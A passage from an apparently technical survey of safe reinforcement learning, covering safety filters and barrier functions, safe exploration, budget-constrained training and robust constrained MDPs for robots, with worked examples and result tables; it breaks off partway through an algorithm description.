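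Punishing the agent for unsafe proposals discourages them, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still make some. They therefore keep the shield on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses its filter in both training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

Cheng and colleagues train a second network to imitate the filter's past corrections and add its output to the policy's proposed action, so learning continues from safe actions. In a pendulum task, the filter had to hold the pendulum at the edge of the safe range under the first policy, but the last policy balanced it without any correction. In a car-following task, agents with the filter never collided, while almost all trials of TRPO and DDPG, another standard algorithm, had collisions without the filter.

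Filters can speed up learning because the agent spends less time on actions that end in failure. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a drifting car heavily at first and less as training went on. The agent learned faster than one without a filter. Early episodes still ended prematurely because the car strayed too far from its path.

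In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train a policy to work without its filter. They filter actions in simulation and add a reward term that discourages the policy from proposing actions that break the barrier condition. Their humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. This suits a robot with noisy sensors and little computing power to spare, but the deployed policy no longer has the filter's guarantee.

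### When filtering costs nothing in the long run

Many researchers have assumed that a filter must lower the return an agent can eventually achieve. Oh and colleagues proved that it need not. They consider tasks in which the probability of failure must be exactly zero, and define a perfect filter as one that always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. Apart from technical conditions, their theorem assumes that:

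- the largest controlled-invariant safe set contains at least one state, and every training episode starts inside it;
- transition probabilities and rewards stay the same over time, and rewards are bounded;
- a perfect filter exists and also stays the same over time.

The agent then remains safe throughout training, whichever learning algorithm it uses. An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with the filter, provided its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold. The best filtered policy earns as much as the best policy that never risks failure. The proof of this last result rests on one equation:

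$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} Q(s, \phi(s,a)) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q(s,a)$$

Here $\phi$ is the filter and $Q$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves every safe action unchanged, so both sides of the equation cover the same actions. The filtered task and the safety-constrained task therefore have the same Bellman equation and solution.

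This supports training the task policy on reward alone and leaving safety to the filter, as *FAITH* (2026) does with a learned filter. But many filters in use are stricter than a perfect one. With $\eta = 0.2$, the barrier filter blocks a 3-metre move that would have left the robot safely 2 metres from the wall. The theorem doesn't cover that filter, and the extra moves it requires can permanently reduce the return.

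Requiring zero risk can also reduce the robot's reward. On the building site, the short route has a 1% chance of a fall, so a perfect filter forbids it and the robot earns 8. With a budget of one fall in 200 trips, it could earn 8.5. If the long route had even a one-in-a-million chance of a fall, the filter would forbid that route too.

Oh and colleagues tested the theory on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. A simulated car had to drive past pillars to a goal in one task and circle quickly inside a square wall in the other. They trained one SAC agent with a rollout filter and another with a learned value filter, and compared both with CPO and with unfiltered SAC, where a violation only ended the episode. Over five random seeds, the agent with the rollout filter had no violations on either task. The agent with the value filter had some, but fewer than unfiltered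 SAC or CPO. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the final returns of the other two, and on the circling task the agent with the rollout filter also learned faster and had the highest return.

The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 or 150,000 steps. The backup policy had already trained for 2 million steps in the simulator, so the filter's safety in training depended on having a simulator where an agent could first learn to stay safe.

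### Policies that are safe by construction

An agent that can choose only between safe controllers doesn't need a separate filter. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated quadcopter a fixed set of stabilising controllers, which differ in how strongly they correct errors in variables such as position and speed. The agent learned which one to use at each moment. Over 40 flights, it had an average return of −1,873 and changed controllers 27 times per flight, compared with −2,353 and 987 times for a policy that picked controllers at random. Neither had an unsafe flight, which supports the idea that safety came from the set of controllers and learning only improved performance.

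The proof guarantees less than this result suggests. Each controller has its own Lyapunov function, so the proof shows that the quadcopter is safe only if it keeps using one controller. Switching between stable controllers can still make a system unstable, because a state inside one controller's safe region may lie outside another's. The random policy switched controllers at almost every one of the 1,000 steps in a flight without trouble, but 40 safe flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

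Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, instead build the filter into the policy network as its last layer. Training has two phases:

1. Train a backup policy to return quickly and safely to a small region around a stable state, where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe.
2. Fix the backup policy and train the task policy. The last layer moves each proposed action to the nearest one that satisfies barrier conditions along the simulated backup path. Training adjusts the network through this layer, so the policy learns to take it into account.

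Only the small region needs a proof in advance, because the layer simulates what the backup policy would do from the current state.

Yun and colleagues tested the method on a simple vehicle that had to stay in a lane and a quadrotor flying a loop under a ceiling. They chose target paths that went outside the safe area, so a safe policy could not follow them exactly. The table shows the typical distance from the path and the share of safe episodes, based on ten trained policies per method and 1,000 episodes per policy.

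| Method | Vehicle: sideways error | Vehicle: safe | Quadrotor: error | Quadrotor: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with multiplier | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| SAC with a large penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Barrier function filter | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Safety layer, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
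| Safety layer, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

The last two rows show how much an overly strict filter can increase errors. Both versions were always safe, but the learned backup policy could recover from more states, so the layer restricted the task policy less. This roughly halved the errors.

In another quadrotor test, Yun and colleagues removed the layer after training and no flights were safe, which shows how much the policy relied on it. When they added the layer only after training, every flight was safe, but the tracking errors were 41–45% larger than when the policy had trained with it.

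### How the guarantee can fail

All these guarantees depend on a model. If wind pushes the robot 10 centimetres towards the wall at every step and the filter's model omits the wind, a move that should reduce the distance from $h$ to $0.8h$ reduces it to $0.8h - 0.1$ instead. A robot that keeps trying to advance hits the wall on its eleventh move. The water-tank shield has the same weakness. If the valve lets in 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening it at 93 litres can overflow the tank.

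Engineers can allow for errors if they know the maximum size. Cheng and colleagues proved that if each step misses the barrier condition by at most $\epsilon$, $h$ never falls below $-\epsilon/\eta$. For the robot in the wind, that is $-0.1/0.2$, or half a metre past the boundary, so the engineers could draw the boundary half a metre in front of the wall. Cheng and colleagues also estimate the model's error from data and plan for the worst case within a confidence interval. Their pendulum stayed safe even though the original model's values for its mass and length were wrong by 40%. But a 95% interval covers only one step, so 95% confidence over a whole run requires a wider interval.

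*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) estimates the safe set from recorded transitions. Its guarantee covers a limited number of steps and allows a small chance of failure. The guarantee also assumes a particular form for the transition probabilities, and it no longer formally holds if engineers keep updating the shield with the same data.

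Inaccurate sensing can do as much damage as a bad model. If the robot's sensor overstates the distance to the wall by half a metre, the filter allows an extra 10 centimetres per move, and the robot again hits the wall on its eleventh move. If the policy and the filter use the same camera, an attacker who falsifies its image can mislead both. Kushwaha and Biron consider systems with many dimensions or incomplete observations the main obstacle to scaling up Lyapunov and barrier methods.

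Finally, the filter may have no safe action to choose. If someone switches it on when the robot is 2 metres from the wall and travelling at 3 metres per second, even full braking is too late. Cheng and colleagues' filter then picks the action that violates the barrier condition least. In Yun and colleagues' method, the backup action always satisfies the conditions, provided the system starts in a state from which the backup policy can recover. Near the ceiling, the learned backup policy could recover from 69% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 36% for the hand-designed one.

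A safe action can also stop being safe when something else moves. Oh and colleagues' rollout filter treats a stopped robot as safe, which is correct among fixed walls and pillars, but on a building site a truck could hit it.

Kushwaha and Biron list this lack of a safe action as an open problem for barrier filters, along with deadlock. Deadlock can occur when the robot's goal is directly behind a pillar and the policy keeps steering straight toward the goal. If the nearest safe action is always to stay put, the robot will remain safely in front of the pillar indefinitely but receive no reward.

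## Learning without accidents along the way

A safety filter needs either prior knowledge of which actions are dangerous or a simulator in which a backup policy can learn to identify them. A robot in an unfamiliar place may have neither, and trying an unknown action can do permanent damage. Safe exploration methods aim to keep the robot within its safety limits while it learns.

### Why safety needs prior knowledge

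Suppose a robot stands at a fork on one of two building sites. On site A, the left path leads to a charging station and the right path ends in a pit that destroys the robot. On site B, the paths are swapped. The two sites look identical from the fork, so the robot must go left with the same probability $q$ on both. Its chance of destruction is $1-q$ on site A and $q$ on site B. These add up to 1, so on at least one site the risk is 50% or more.

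This is true of every learning algorithm, because the robot has no data to learn from until it has made the fatal choice. It could stay still, but then it would earn no reward, and it would still need prior knowledge that doing so is safe.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Learning theory usually avoids it by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake, for example because somebody resets it after each episode. Without that assumption, the agent needs prior knowledge or outside help. Some theories avoid the problem only through how they define success. They compare the agent with the best policy from wherever it has ended up, so a robot in the pit counts as successful because it could do nothing better there.

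Ambitious learning goals make the danger worse. An asymptotically optimal agent is one whose performance eventually approaches the best possible in every environment it might face. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that such an agent must keep trying everything. It therefore ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself. (The proof excludes environments that offer near-maximal reward forever, where an agent could stop exploring.)

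### Growing a safe region

The most common kind of prior knowledge is that nearby places are about equally safe. Suppose a place is dangerous if its safety margin is below 0, the margin falls by at most 0.2 per metre, and a robot stands where the margin is at least 0.6. Every place within 3 metres is safe, because the margin can't fall below 0 over that distance. The robot drives 3 metres east and measures a margin of 0.5, with an error of at most 0.1. The true margin there is at least 0.4, so every place within 2 metres of the new position is also safe. If the robot had measured 0.1, the true margin could be 0, and it would have no evidence that the ground beyond was safe.

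Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeMDP. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses measurements at some places to predict the margin everywhere. For each place $s$ it gives a mean $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$, which is larger far from any measurement. The algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate $l(s) = \mu(s) - \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s)$ and an optimistic one $u(s) = \mu(s) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s)$, where $\beta$ sets how cautious the robot is. Starting from a few states known to be safe, it repeats these steps:

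1. Update the Gaussian process with all measurements so far.
2. Certify every state $s$ for which some state $s'$ in the present safe region satisfies $l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$. Here $d$ is distance, $L$ is the fastest the margin can fall (0.2 per metre in the example), and $h$ is the lowest safe margin.
3. Of these, keep only the states that the robot can reach from the safe region and return from without leaving certified ground.
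4. Find the states where a measurement as good as $u(s)$ would certify new ground. Drive to the most uncertain of them by the shortest safe path, and measure there.
5. Stop when no such state remains or when all of them are known accurately enough.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the robot never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores all the ground that any method could certify as safe at the same accuracy. The proof assumes a finite number of states, movements with predictable results, and correct limits, set in advance, on how abruptly the margin can change. If the margin can actually fall by 0.3 per metre, a margin of 0.6 covers only 2 metres, and the robot may come to harm in the third. The robot also never reaches safe ground beyond a dangerous strip, even if the reward there is high.

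They tested SafeMDP on elevation data from Mars, with a simulated rover that could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. The test area had a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe action. A rover that moved at random soon attempted an unsafe action. A version that skipped step 4 and measured the most uncertain safe place stayed safe but explored much less of the area. For these runs, the researchers used a narrower confidence interval than the theorem requires, so the theorem's guarantee for the whole run doesn't apply.

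### Being able to return

Another version of the rover never tried to climb a steep slope, but it didn't check whether it could get back and soon reached a place with no safe way out. Step 3 prevents this, following an idea from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012). The paper defines a policy as safe if the agent, recalled at an unpredictable moment, could still return home with at least a chosen probability. A beginner flying a model helicopter does something similar by staying low enough to land safely if the engine is switched off.

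Under this definition, labelling each state as safe or unsafe isn't enough, because safety also depends on how often the policy visits the state. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of getting permanently stuck each time it goes through a corridor, and it must have at least an 80% chance of getting home. One round trip through the corridor has an 81% chance of success, which is acceptable, but two round trips have only a 66% chance.

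A robot also needs a single return plan that works in enough of the environments it considers possible. If a room has two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, entering is dangerous for a robot that doesn't know which is which, even though a way back exists. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to check but may rule out some safe policies. It safely explored grids of up to 50 by 100 squares.

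### Asking for help

A robot with too little prior knowledge could ask somebody who has more. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in its current situation. They assumed that advice for one situation is almost as good in a similar one, which is the same kind of assumption as assuming that a margin falls by at most 0.2 per metre.

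Even so, they proved that in general an agent must either keep asking the mentor at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless, the agent can ask less and less often while its total extra risk compared with the mentor's shrinks towards zero.

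The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must also earn reward. Its guarantee is weak when a situation takes many numbers to describe. The shortfall compared with the mentor grows with the number of steps $T$ as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is how many numbers describe a situation. Under this bound, halving the average shortfall per step takes 16 times as many steps when $n = 1$ and about 4 million times as many when $n = 10$.

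### Ways of counting accidents

Suppose three robots each make 10,000 training trips and learn the same safe policy. One never falls, another falls 20 times in its first week, and the third falls 3,000 times. All three would score the same on a test of their finished policies, but on a real site the third robot would have been wrecked long before it finished learning.

Many guarantees fall between promising no accidents during training and promising only a safe policy at the end. They require every policy used in training to keep its *expected* cost within a budget. If the budget is one fall in 200 trips, the robot may still fall about 50 times in 10,000 trips. Wagner and colleagues object that any budget above zero reflects an arbitrary idea of acceptable risk. They also found that the cost a method needs in order to learn ranges from well below 1 per episode on some simulated tasks to about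 17 on the hardest navigation tasks.

A low average risk can also add up to near-certain disaster. If each decision has a 0.1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 10,000 decisions is about 1 in 22,000. When harm is irreversible, the total risk over all of training is therefore the figure to report.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about harm

SafeMDP stores an estimate for every state, which is impractical for a fast vehicle. Recent methods instead learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and track how uncertain its predictions are. Uncertainty makes an action more attractive because there is more to learn from it, but it also raises the action's estimated risk. If a path might have an excellent reward but might also have a 3% fall rate, it is worth investigating, but the robot can't take it until more data have lowered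 the estimated fall rate.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy that is safe but earns little, for example one trained in an imperfect simulator. Their method, SOOPER, lets a more adventurous policy act at step $t$ only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, $d$ is the budget, and $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the condition fails, the cautious policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 25, the agent has incurred a cost of 10, and the model predicts a further cost of 9. Without discounting, adding 8 for uncertainty brings the total to 27, so the agent can't take the action. If more data reduce the uncertainty term to 4, the total falls to 23 and the agent can take it.

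The adventurous policy trains inside the world model, where accidents are harmless. Each simulated episode ends when the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would earn. It therefore learns to avoid takeovers when it can safely do better. Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the policy used in every real episode keeps expected cost within budget and performance approaches the best possible. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the model's error estimates are correct.

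*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces SBSRL, which handles uncertainty by drawing $M$ possible versions of the world and accepting a policy only if its expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. SBSRL also requires each policy to visit enough uncertain situations, and it stops exploring when no safe policy can do so.

The safety proof needs at least one of the sampled worlds to be close to the real one. For a failure probability of $\delta$, this takes

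$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\left(1 - e^{-kD}\right)}$$

samples, where $D$ is the number of state variables and $k$ depends on the accuracy required and how wrong the initial model might be. If $k$ is 3 and $\delta$ is 5%, two state variables need about 1,200 samples and seven need about 4 billion. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks, so the proof doesn't cover their experiments.

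The method still mostly stayed within budget in experiments. The Gaussian-process version was tested on swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with five random seeds each. Two of the three ways of drawing samples produced no violations on either task. The third slightly exceeded the budget on the cart task, where each run's worst trajectory went over by 0.025 on average. A version that checked only the average predicted world exceeded the budget on both tasks. On five larger simulated tasks, the neural-network version stayed within budget throughout 25 training runs per task.

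### Learning from data known to be safe

An agent can also avoid dangerous exploration by learning from data collected by a policy that is already safe. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) collects all its training data with such a behaviour policy, or uses a recorded dataset with no unsafe states. The behaviour policy can be mediocre, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to learn from them.

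The agent then has no examples of danger, and a neural network may give an action it has never seen a very high value. To counter this, Lim and colleagues use the learning target

$$y = r + \gamma\lambda \log \sum_{a} \tilde{\pi}_b(a \mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a)/\lambda}$$

where $\tilde{\pi}_b$ is the behaviour policy with a small probability added to every action and $\lambda$ sets how far the agent may depart from it. Suppose a familiar action has a value of 5, an untried one has a mistaken value of 10, and their probabilities under $\tilde{\pi}_b$ are 99% and 1%. Ordinary Q-learning would value the next state at 10. With $\lambda = 2$, the new formula gives 5.2.

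The finished policy can still be unsafe. In this example, it would take the untried action 11% of the time. Training itself is free of accidents only if the behaviour policy is as safe as the method assumes.

Lim and colleagues tested the method with five seeds on FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with holes, and CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. On FrozenLake, the agent entered no unsafe states during training and outperformed its behaviour policy. On CartPole, it reached the best possible score with discrete actions. With continuous actions and only recorded data, it became too cautious and scored poorly. The researchers measured safety on CartPole by the largest pole angle and did not report the number of failures.

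### Keeping every update within budget

An agent that starts with a safe policy can try to improve it without ever leaving the set of safe policies. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, aim for training that can stop at any moment and leave a safe policy behind. Let $V(\theta)$ be the expected cost minus the budget for a policy with parameters $\theta$. Their algorithm, RL-SGF, looks for the new parameters $y$ that most improve return while satisfying

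$$\alpha h V(\theta) + \nabla V(\theta)^\top (y - \theta) + \frac{1}{2h}\|y - \theta\|^2 \le 0$$

The middle term is the predicted change in cost, and the last term allows for error in that prediction. If the policy is 10 units under budget and $\alpha h = 0.5$, these two terms may total at most 5, so the new policy is at least 5 units under budget. A control barrier function limits a robot's approach to a wall in the same way.

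The algorithm estimates costs and gradients from episodes. With enough episodes, each update produces a safe policy with high probability. The number required rises steeply as the policy's cost approaches the budget, because halving the room for error takes about four times as many episodes.

Mestres and colleagues tested RL-SGF on two simulated robots that had to reach a target among obstacles on a flat surface. One could move in any direction, and the other had to steer. For five runs per method, the table shows the share of policies over budget during training and the average return over the last 100 updates.

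| Method | Free-moving robot: over budget | Return | Steered robot: over budget | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier starting at 0 | 73% | −53.0 | 98% | −60.5 |
| Multiplier starting at 4 | 15% | −55.5 | 17% | −60.7 |
| CPO | 0.12% | −41.3 | 0.28% | −61.5 |
| RL-SGF | 0.04% | −40.0 | 0.17% | −48.0 |

RL-SGF did best on every measure. For the steered robot, it produced about seven over-budget policies in 4,000 updates, and training usually started with an unsafe policy. RL-SGF is only slightly safer than CPO, and most of its advantage is higher return.

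These figures count policies that went over budget, not collisions, and the budget was generous. Even without discounting, staying within it guaranteed only that the free-moving robot would avoid obstacles on at least half its trips. For the steered robot, the same calculation gives no guarantee. The actual collision rates may have been much lower than the budget allowed.

### Which methods have run on real machines

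SOOPER and SBSRL have both learned on a real remote-controlled race car. The car made 60 decisions a second and had to drive around tyres to reach a goal. SOOPER started with a policy from a simulator and roughly doubled that policy's reward. Its average safety cost over five runs stayed within the limit throughout.

SBSRL started with 25,000 recorded steps, about seven minutes of driving, from a safe but slow policy. It then learned on the car for 75 episodes in each of three runs. Cost measured the energy lost in collisions, and the budget was set to allow light contact with the tyres. SBSRL improved on the starting policy and stayed within budget on average, while a version that ignored disagreement between its models had higher costs. Even if none of the 225 episodes included a serious crash, the data would be compatible with a crash rate of up to about 1.3% per episode.

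A policy can also learn in a simulator and then run on a machine without further training. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) did this with a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, which flew between waypoints without colliding. The method extends RL-SGF's approach so that it can limit the probability of a collision during an episode. It also allows for the biased estimates that algorithms such as PPO produce, although the experiments didn't meet all the assumptions of the proof. Any accidents during training happened in the simulator, so these tests are evidence about the finished policies, not about safe learning on hardware.

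Physical robots have also learned with simpler methods or more prior knowledge. Turchetta and colleagues cite earlier work that tuned a quadrotor's controller with a related Gaussian-process method, though Wendl and colleagues note that such methods can handle only a few parameters. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ATACOM, a safety layer that restricts a robot to movements compatible with its constraints. Researchers have used ATACOM to fine-tune policies on a real air-hockey robot. It needs little computation but slows exploration, especially early in training.

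## Keeping constraints when an adversary interferes

The robot that chooses between its two routes by coin toss stays within its budget of one fall in 200 trips because the short route has a 1% fall rate. If ice raises that rate to 5%, the same policy leads to falls on 2.5% of trips, five times the budget. Most methods for keeping to a budget assume that the real environment matches the training environment, so their guarantees don't cover changes like this.

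Robust training doesn't ensure that an agent respects its safety limits, because a policy can earn a high return by breaking them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with a version of RARL on three simulated control tasks and gave it a bonus for staying within safety limits. It broke the limits heavily even when nothing disturbed it. Two kinds of agent trained for safety but not robustness stayed within the limits when undisturbed but broke them under attack.

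### Attacks that raise the return

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied how false observations affect agents with a cost budget. Earlier attacks tried to reduce the agent's reward, but this can also keep the agent further from danger. On one task, an attack designed to change the agent's actions as much as possible raised its cost less than random noise did.

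Liu and colleagues proposed two other attacks. The maximum-cost attack picks the permitted false reading that leads to the highest expected cost. The maximum-reward attack picks the one that leads to the highest expected return:

$$\nu(s) = \arg\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})}\left[Q_r(s,a)\right]$$

Here $Q_r(s,a)$ is the expected return after action $a$ in the true state $s$. Replacing it with the expected cost gives the maximum-cost attack.

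An attacker can make a safe agent violate its constraint by raising its reward, because a safe agent has usually given up reward to stay within budget. If its policy is the best one within the budget, any policy that earns more reward must exceed the budget. For example, an attacker could falsify the coin-tossing robot's camera image so that the robot always takes the short route. Its fall rate would double to 1%, but an operator who watched only the return would see an improvement, from 8.5 to 9.0.

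The table shows average return followed by average cost, with no attack and under the maximum-reward attack. The Run tasks reward speed but penalise exceeding a speed limit or crossing a boundary. Car-Circle rewards driving around a circle that is wider than the safe area. All agents use PPO with a PID multiplier.

| Training | Car-Run: no attack | Attack | Ant-Run: no attack | Attack | Car-Circle: no attack | Attack |
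|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 703 / 1.3 | 714 / 121 | 447 / 1.3 | 296 / 89 |
| Random noise | 557 / 0 | 583 / 184 | 698 / 1.3 | 678 / 81 | 430 / 0.1 | 313 / 95 |
| Smoothness penalty | 534 / 0 | 567 / 12 | 700 / 0.7 | 724 / 123 | 436 / 0.3 | 469 / 94 |
| Maximum-cost attack | 506 / 0 | 549 / 0.02 | 615 / 0 | 676 / 5.3 | 270 / 0 | 248 / 9.0 |
| Maximum-reward attack | 498 / 0 | 552 / 0.04 | 596 / 0 | 679 / 1.6 | 275 / 0 | 281 / 1.7 |

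The smoothness penalty preserved return under attack on all three tasks, but on two of them the cost still rose to about 100. Judged by return, the usual measure of robustness, the Ant-Run agent resisted the attack perfectly. The attack is not always hard to notice, though, since it cut the undefended agent's return by a third on Car-Circle.

The last two rows show the defence that Liu and colleagues proposed, which trains the agent on readings falsified by one of the two attacks and gradually increases the attack's strength. It nearly eliminated the extra cost on Car-Run and greatly reduced it elsewhere. Without an attack, however, agents trained this way earned 10–15% less return on the Run tasks and about 40% less on Car-Circle. The tests used the same kinds of attack as the training, at the same strength, so a more thorough search might still find attacks that cause high costs.

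### A budget for every plausible environment

A robust constrained MDP applies the same idea to uncertain transition probabilities. The policy must stay within budget under every table in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J_C(\pi, P) \le d$$

Suppose the short route's fall rate can be as high as 5%, and the budget is still 0.5%. If the robot takes the short route with probability $q$, its worst-case fall rate is $0.05q$, so $q$ can be at most 0.1. At the nominal fall rate of 1%, the robot then falls on only one trip in 1,000, and its return is $8 + 0.1 = 8.1$, compared with 8.5 for the coin toss. Protecting against ice therefore lowers the robot's return by 0.4 points when there is no ice.

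That calculation applies the worst case to the budget but maximises the nominal return. The full problem above applies the worst case to the return as well. At a 5% fall rate the short route is worth only 5, so taking it on 10% of trips would reduce the worst-case return from 8 to 7.7. The robot therefore always takes the long route, and the budget has no effect. The first version suits engineers who want protection against harm but not against low reward.

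### When the two worst cases differ

In the route example, a 5% fall rate is the worst case for both reward and cost. But suppose a headwind lowers a robot's reward by 3 points and never tips it over, while a crosswind tips it over on 2% of trips and doesn't affect its reward. The robust constrained MDP uses the return in the headwind and the cost in the crosswind.

A Lagrangian method with a single adversary can miss the crosswind. If the multiplier is 100, the headwind lowers the combined score by 3 and the crosswind by only $100 \times 0.02 = 2$, so the adversary chooses the headwind. The robot doesn't fall in the headwind, and the multiplier drops because the robot appears to be within its budget. Yet in a crosswind the robot would fall four times as often as its budget allows.

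Using a separate adversary for each term fixes this error but can leave the duality gap found in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. In the paper's two-state example, the agent earns reward in one state and must spend some time in the other to meet the constraint. Each attempt to move there succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%. The worst case for reward is 75%, because the agent leaves the rewarding state more often, and the worst case for the constraint is 25%. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a required constraint score of 0.1, the paper's formulas give 1.727 for the best permitted policy and 1.755 for the dual problem.

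The gap comes from the agent's lack of memory. The agent could meet the constraint and earn 1.755 by tossing a weighted coin once per episode, with a 45% chance of always trying to move in that episode and a 55% chance of never trying. But it would have to remember the result.

Even without a gap, training can get stuck. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, constructed a task with two possible environments, where changing the action improves the objective in one but worsens the constraint in the other. The two gradients cancel, so policy-gradient training stops at a poor policy. To avoid this, they set a target for the objective and use each update to improve only the objective or the constraint, whichever is further from its goal.

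Kitamura and colleagues originally claimed that this always finds a nearly optimal policy, but according to an erratum, the proof is wrong and the problem is NP-hard even for sa-rectangular sets. Rectified Robust Policy Optimization also alternates between reward and constraints, but its guarantee allows an error proportional to the size of the uncertainty set. In a grid world like the building site, it learned a long, safe path, while a non-robust version learned a shorter path that was dangerous on slippery ground. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) addresses tasks that run indefinitely and also does not rely on duality.

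### Memory and the number of samples

*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) gives another example of why memory matters. An agent passes through one of two rooms, chosen at random. One room gives a reward point and the other a safety point. In a final room, the agent chooses which kind of point to collect. It must average at least one safety point per episode. An agent that remembers its path collects whichever kind it is missing and always finishes with one of each.

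An agent without memory can do equally well if the first two rooms are equally likely. But if nature can shift the odds to 75:25 in either direction, the agent must guard against both too few safety points and too little reward at once. It must choose the safety point at least 75% of the time, which reduces its guaranteed reward to 0.5. Neither a rectangular robust MDP without constraints nor a constrained MDP with known probabilities ever requires this kind of memory.

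Ganguly and Ghosh therefore let the agent see its remaining budget. Their algorithm works backward from the last step and, at each state and budget level, finds the best mixture of actions whose worst-case cost fits. For total variation sets, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, it needs on the order of

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\epsilon^2}$$

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. With high probability, the resulting policy exceeds the budget by at most $\epsilon$ in the worst case. Its worst-case return is at most $\epsilon$ below that of any policy that stays within budget in every possible episode. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and an error of 1, the formula gives 100 trillion samples. Chi-squared and KL sets need additional factors, and the KL factor grows as the rarest outcome becomes less likely.

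The result assumes finitely many states and actions, sa-rectangular sets, known costs, and a simulator that returns samples from any state. It also assumes that some policy stays within budget in every possible episode, not just on average. For the building-site robot, that means never falling. The long route satisfies this with a KL set, but a total variation set allows falls on that route too, so no policy qualifies and the guarantee doesn't apply.

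In a test where a swimmer had to limit injuries in a river, the algorithm's average cost was 4.4, just within the budget of 4.5. Four methods without memory averaged between 6.0 and 11.5, but Ganguly and Ghosh had chosen the budget so that none of them could meet it. When the budget was 7 or 30, all the methods stayed within it and earned similar returns, so memory mattered mainly when the budget was tight.

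### Learning against an adversary that reacts

An uncertainty set is a poor description of a driver who speeds up to close a gap when another car tries to merge. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, instead treat the other driver as an adversary whose actions help determine the next state. Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, scores a policy $\pi$ against an adversary $\nu$ by

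$$J(\pi,\nu) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi,\nu) - d\big)$$

Unlike an ordinary multiplier, $\lambda$ stays fixed at a high value, and the penalty is zero when the agent is within budget. In the wind example, with $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the crosswind puts the robot 0.015 over budget and lowers the score by 15, so the adversary chooses it over the headwind. If the robot learns to withstand the crosswind, the adversary goes back to attacking the robot's reward.

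Each episode of training has four steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the next state from the present state and both players' actions, and estimate the model's error.
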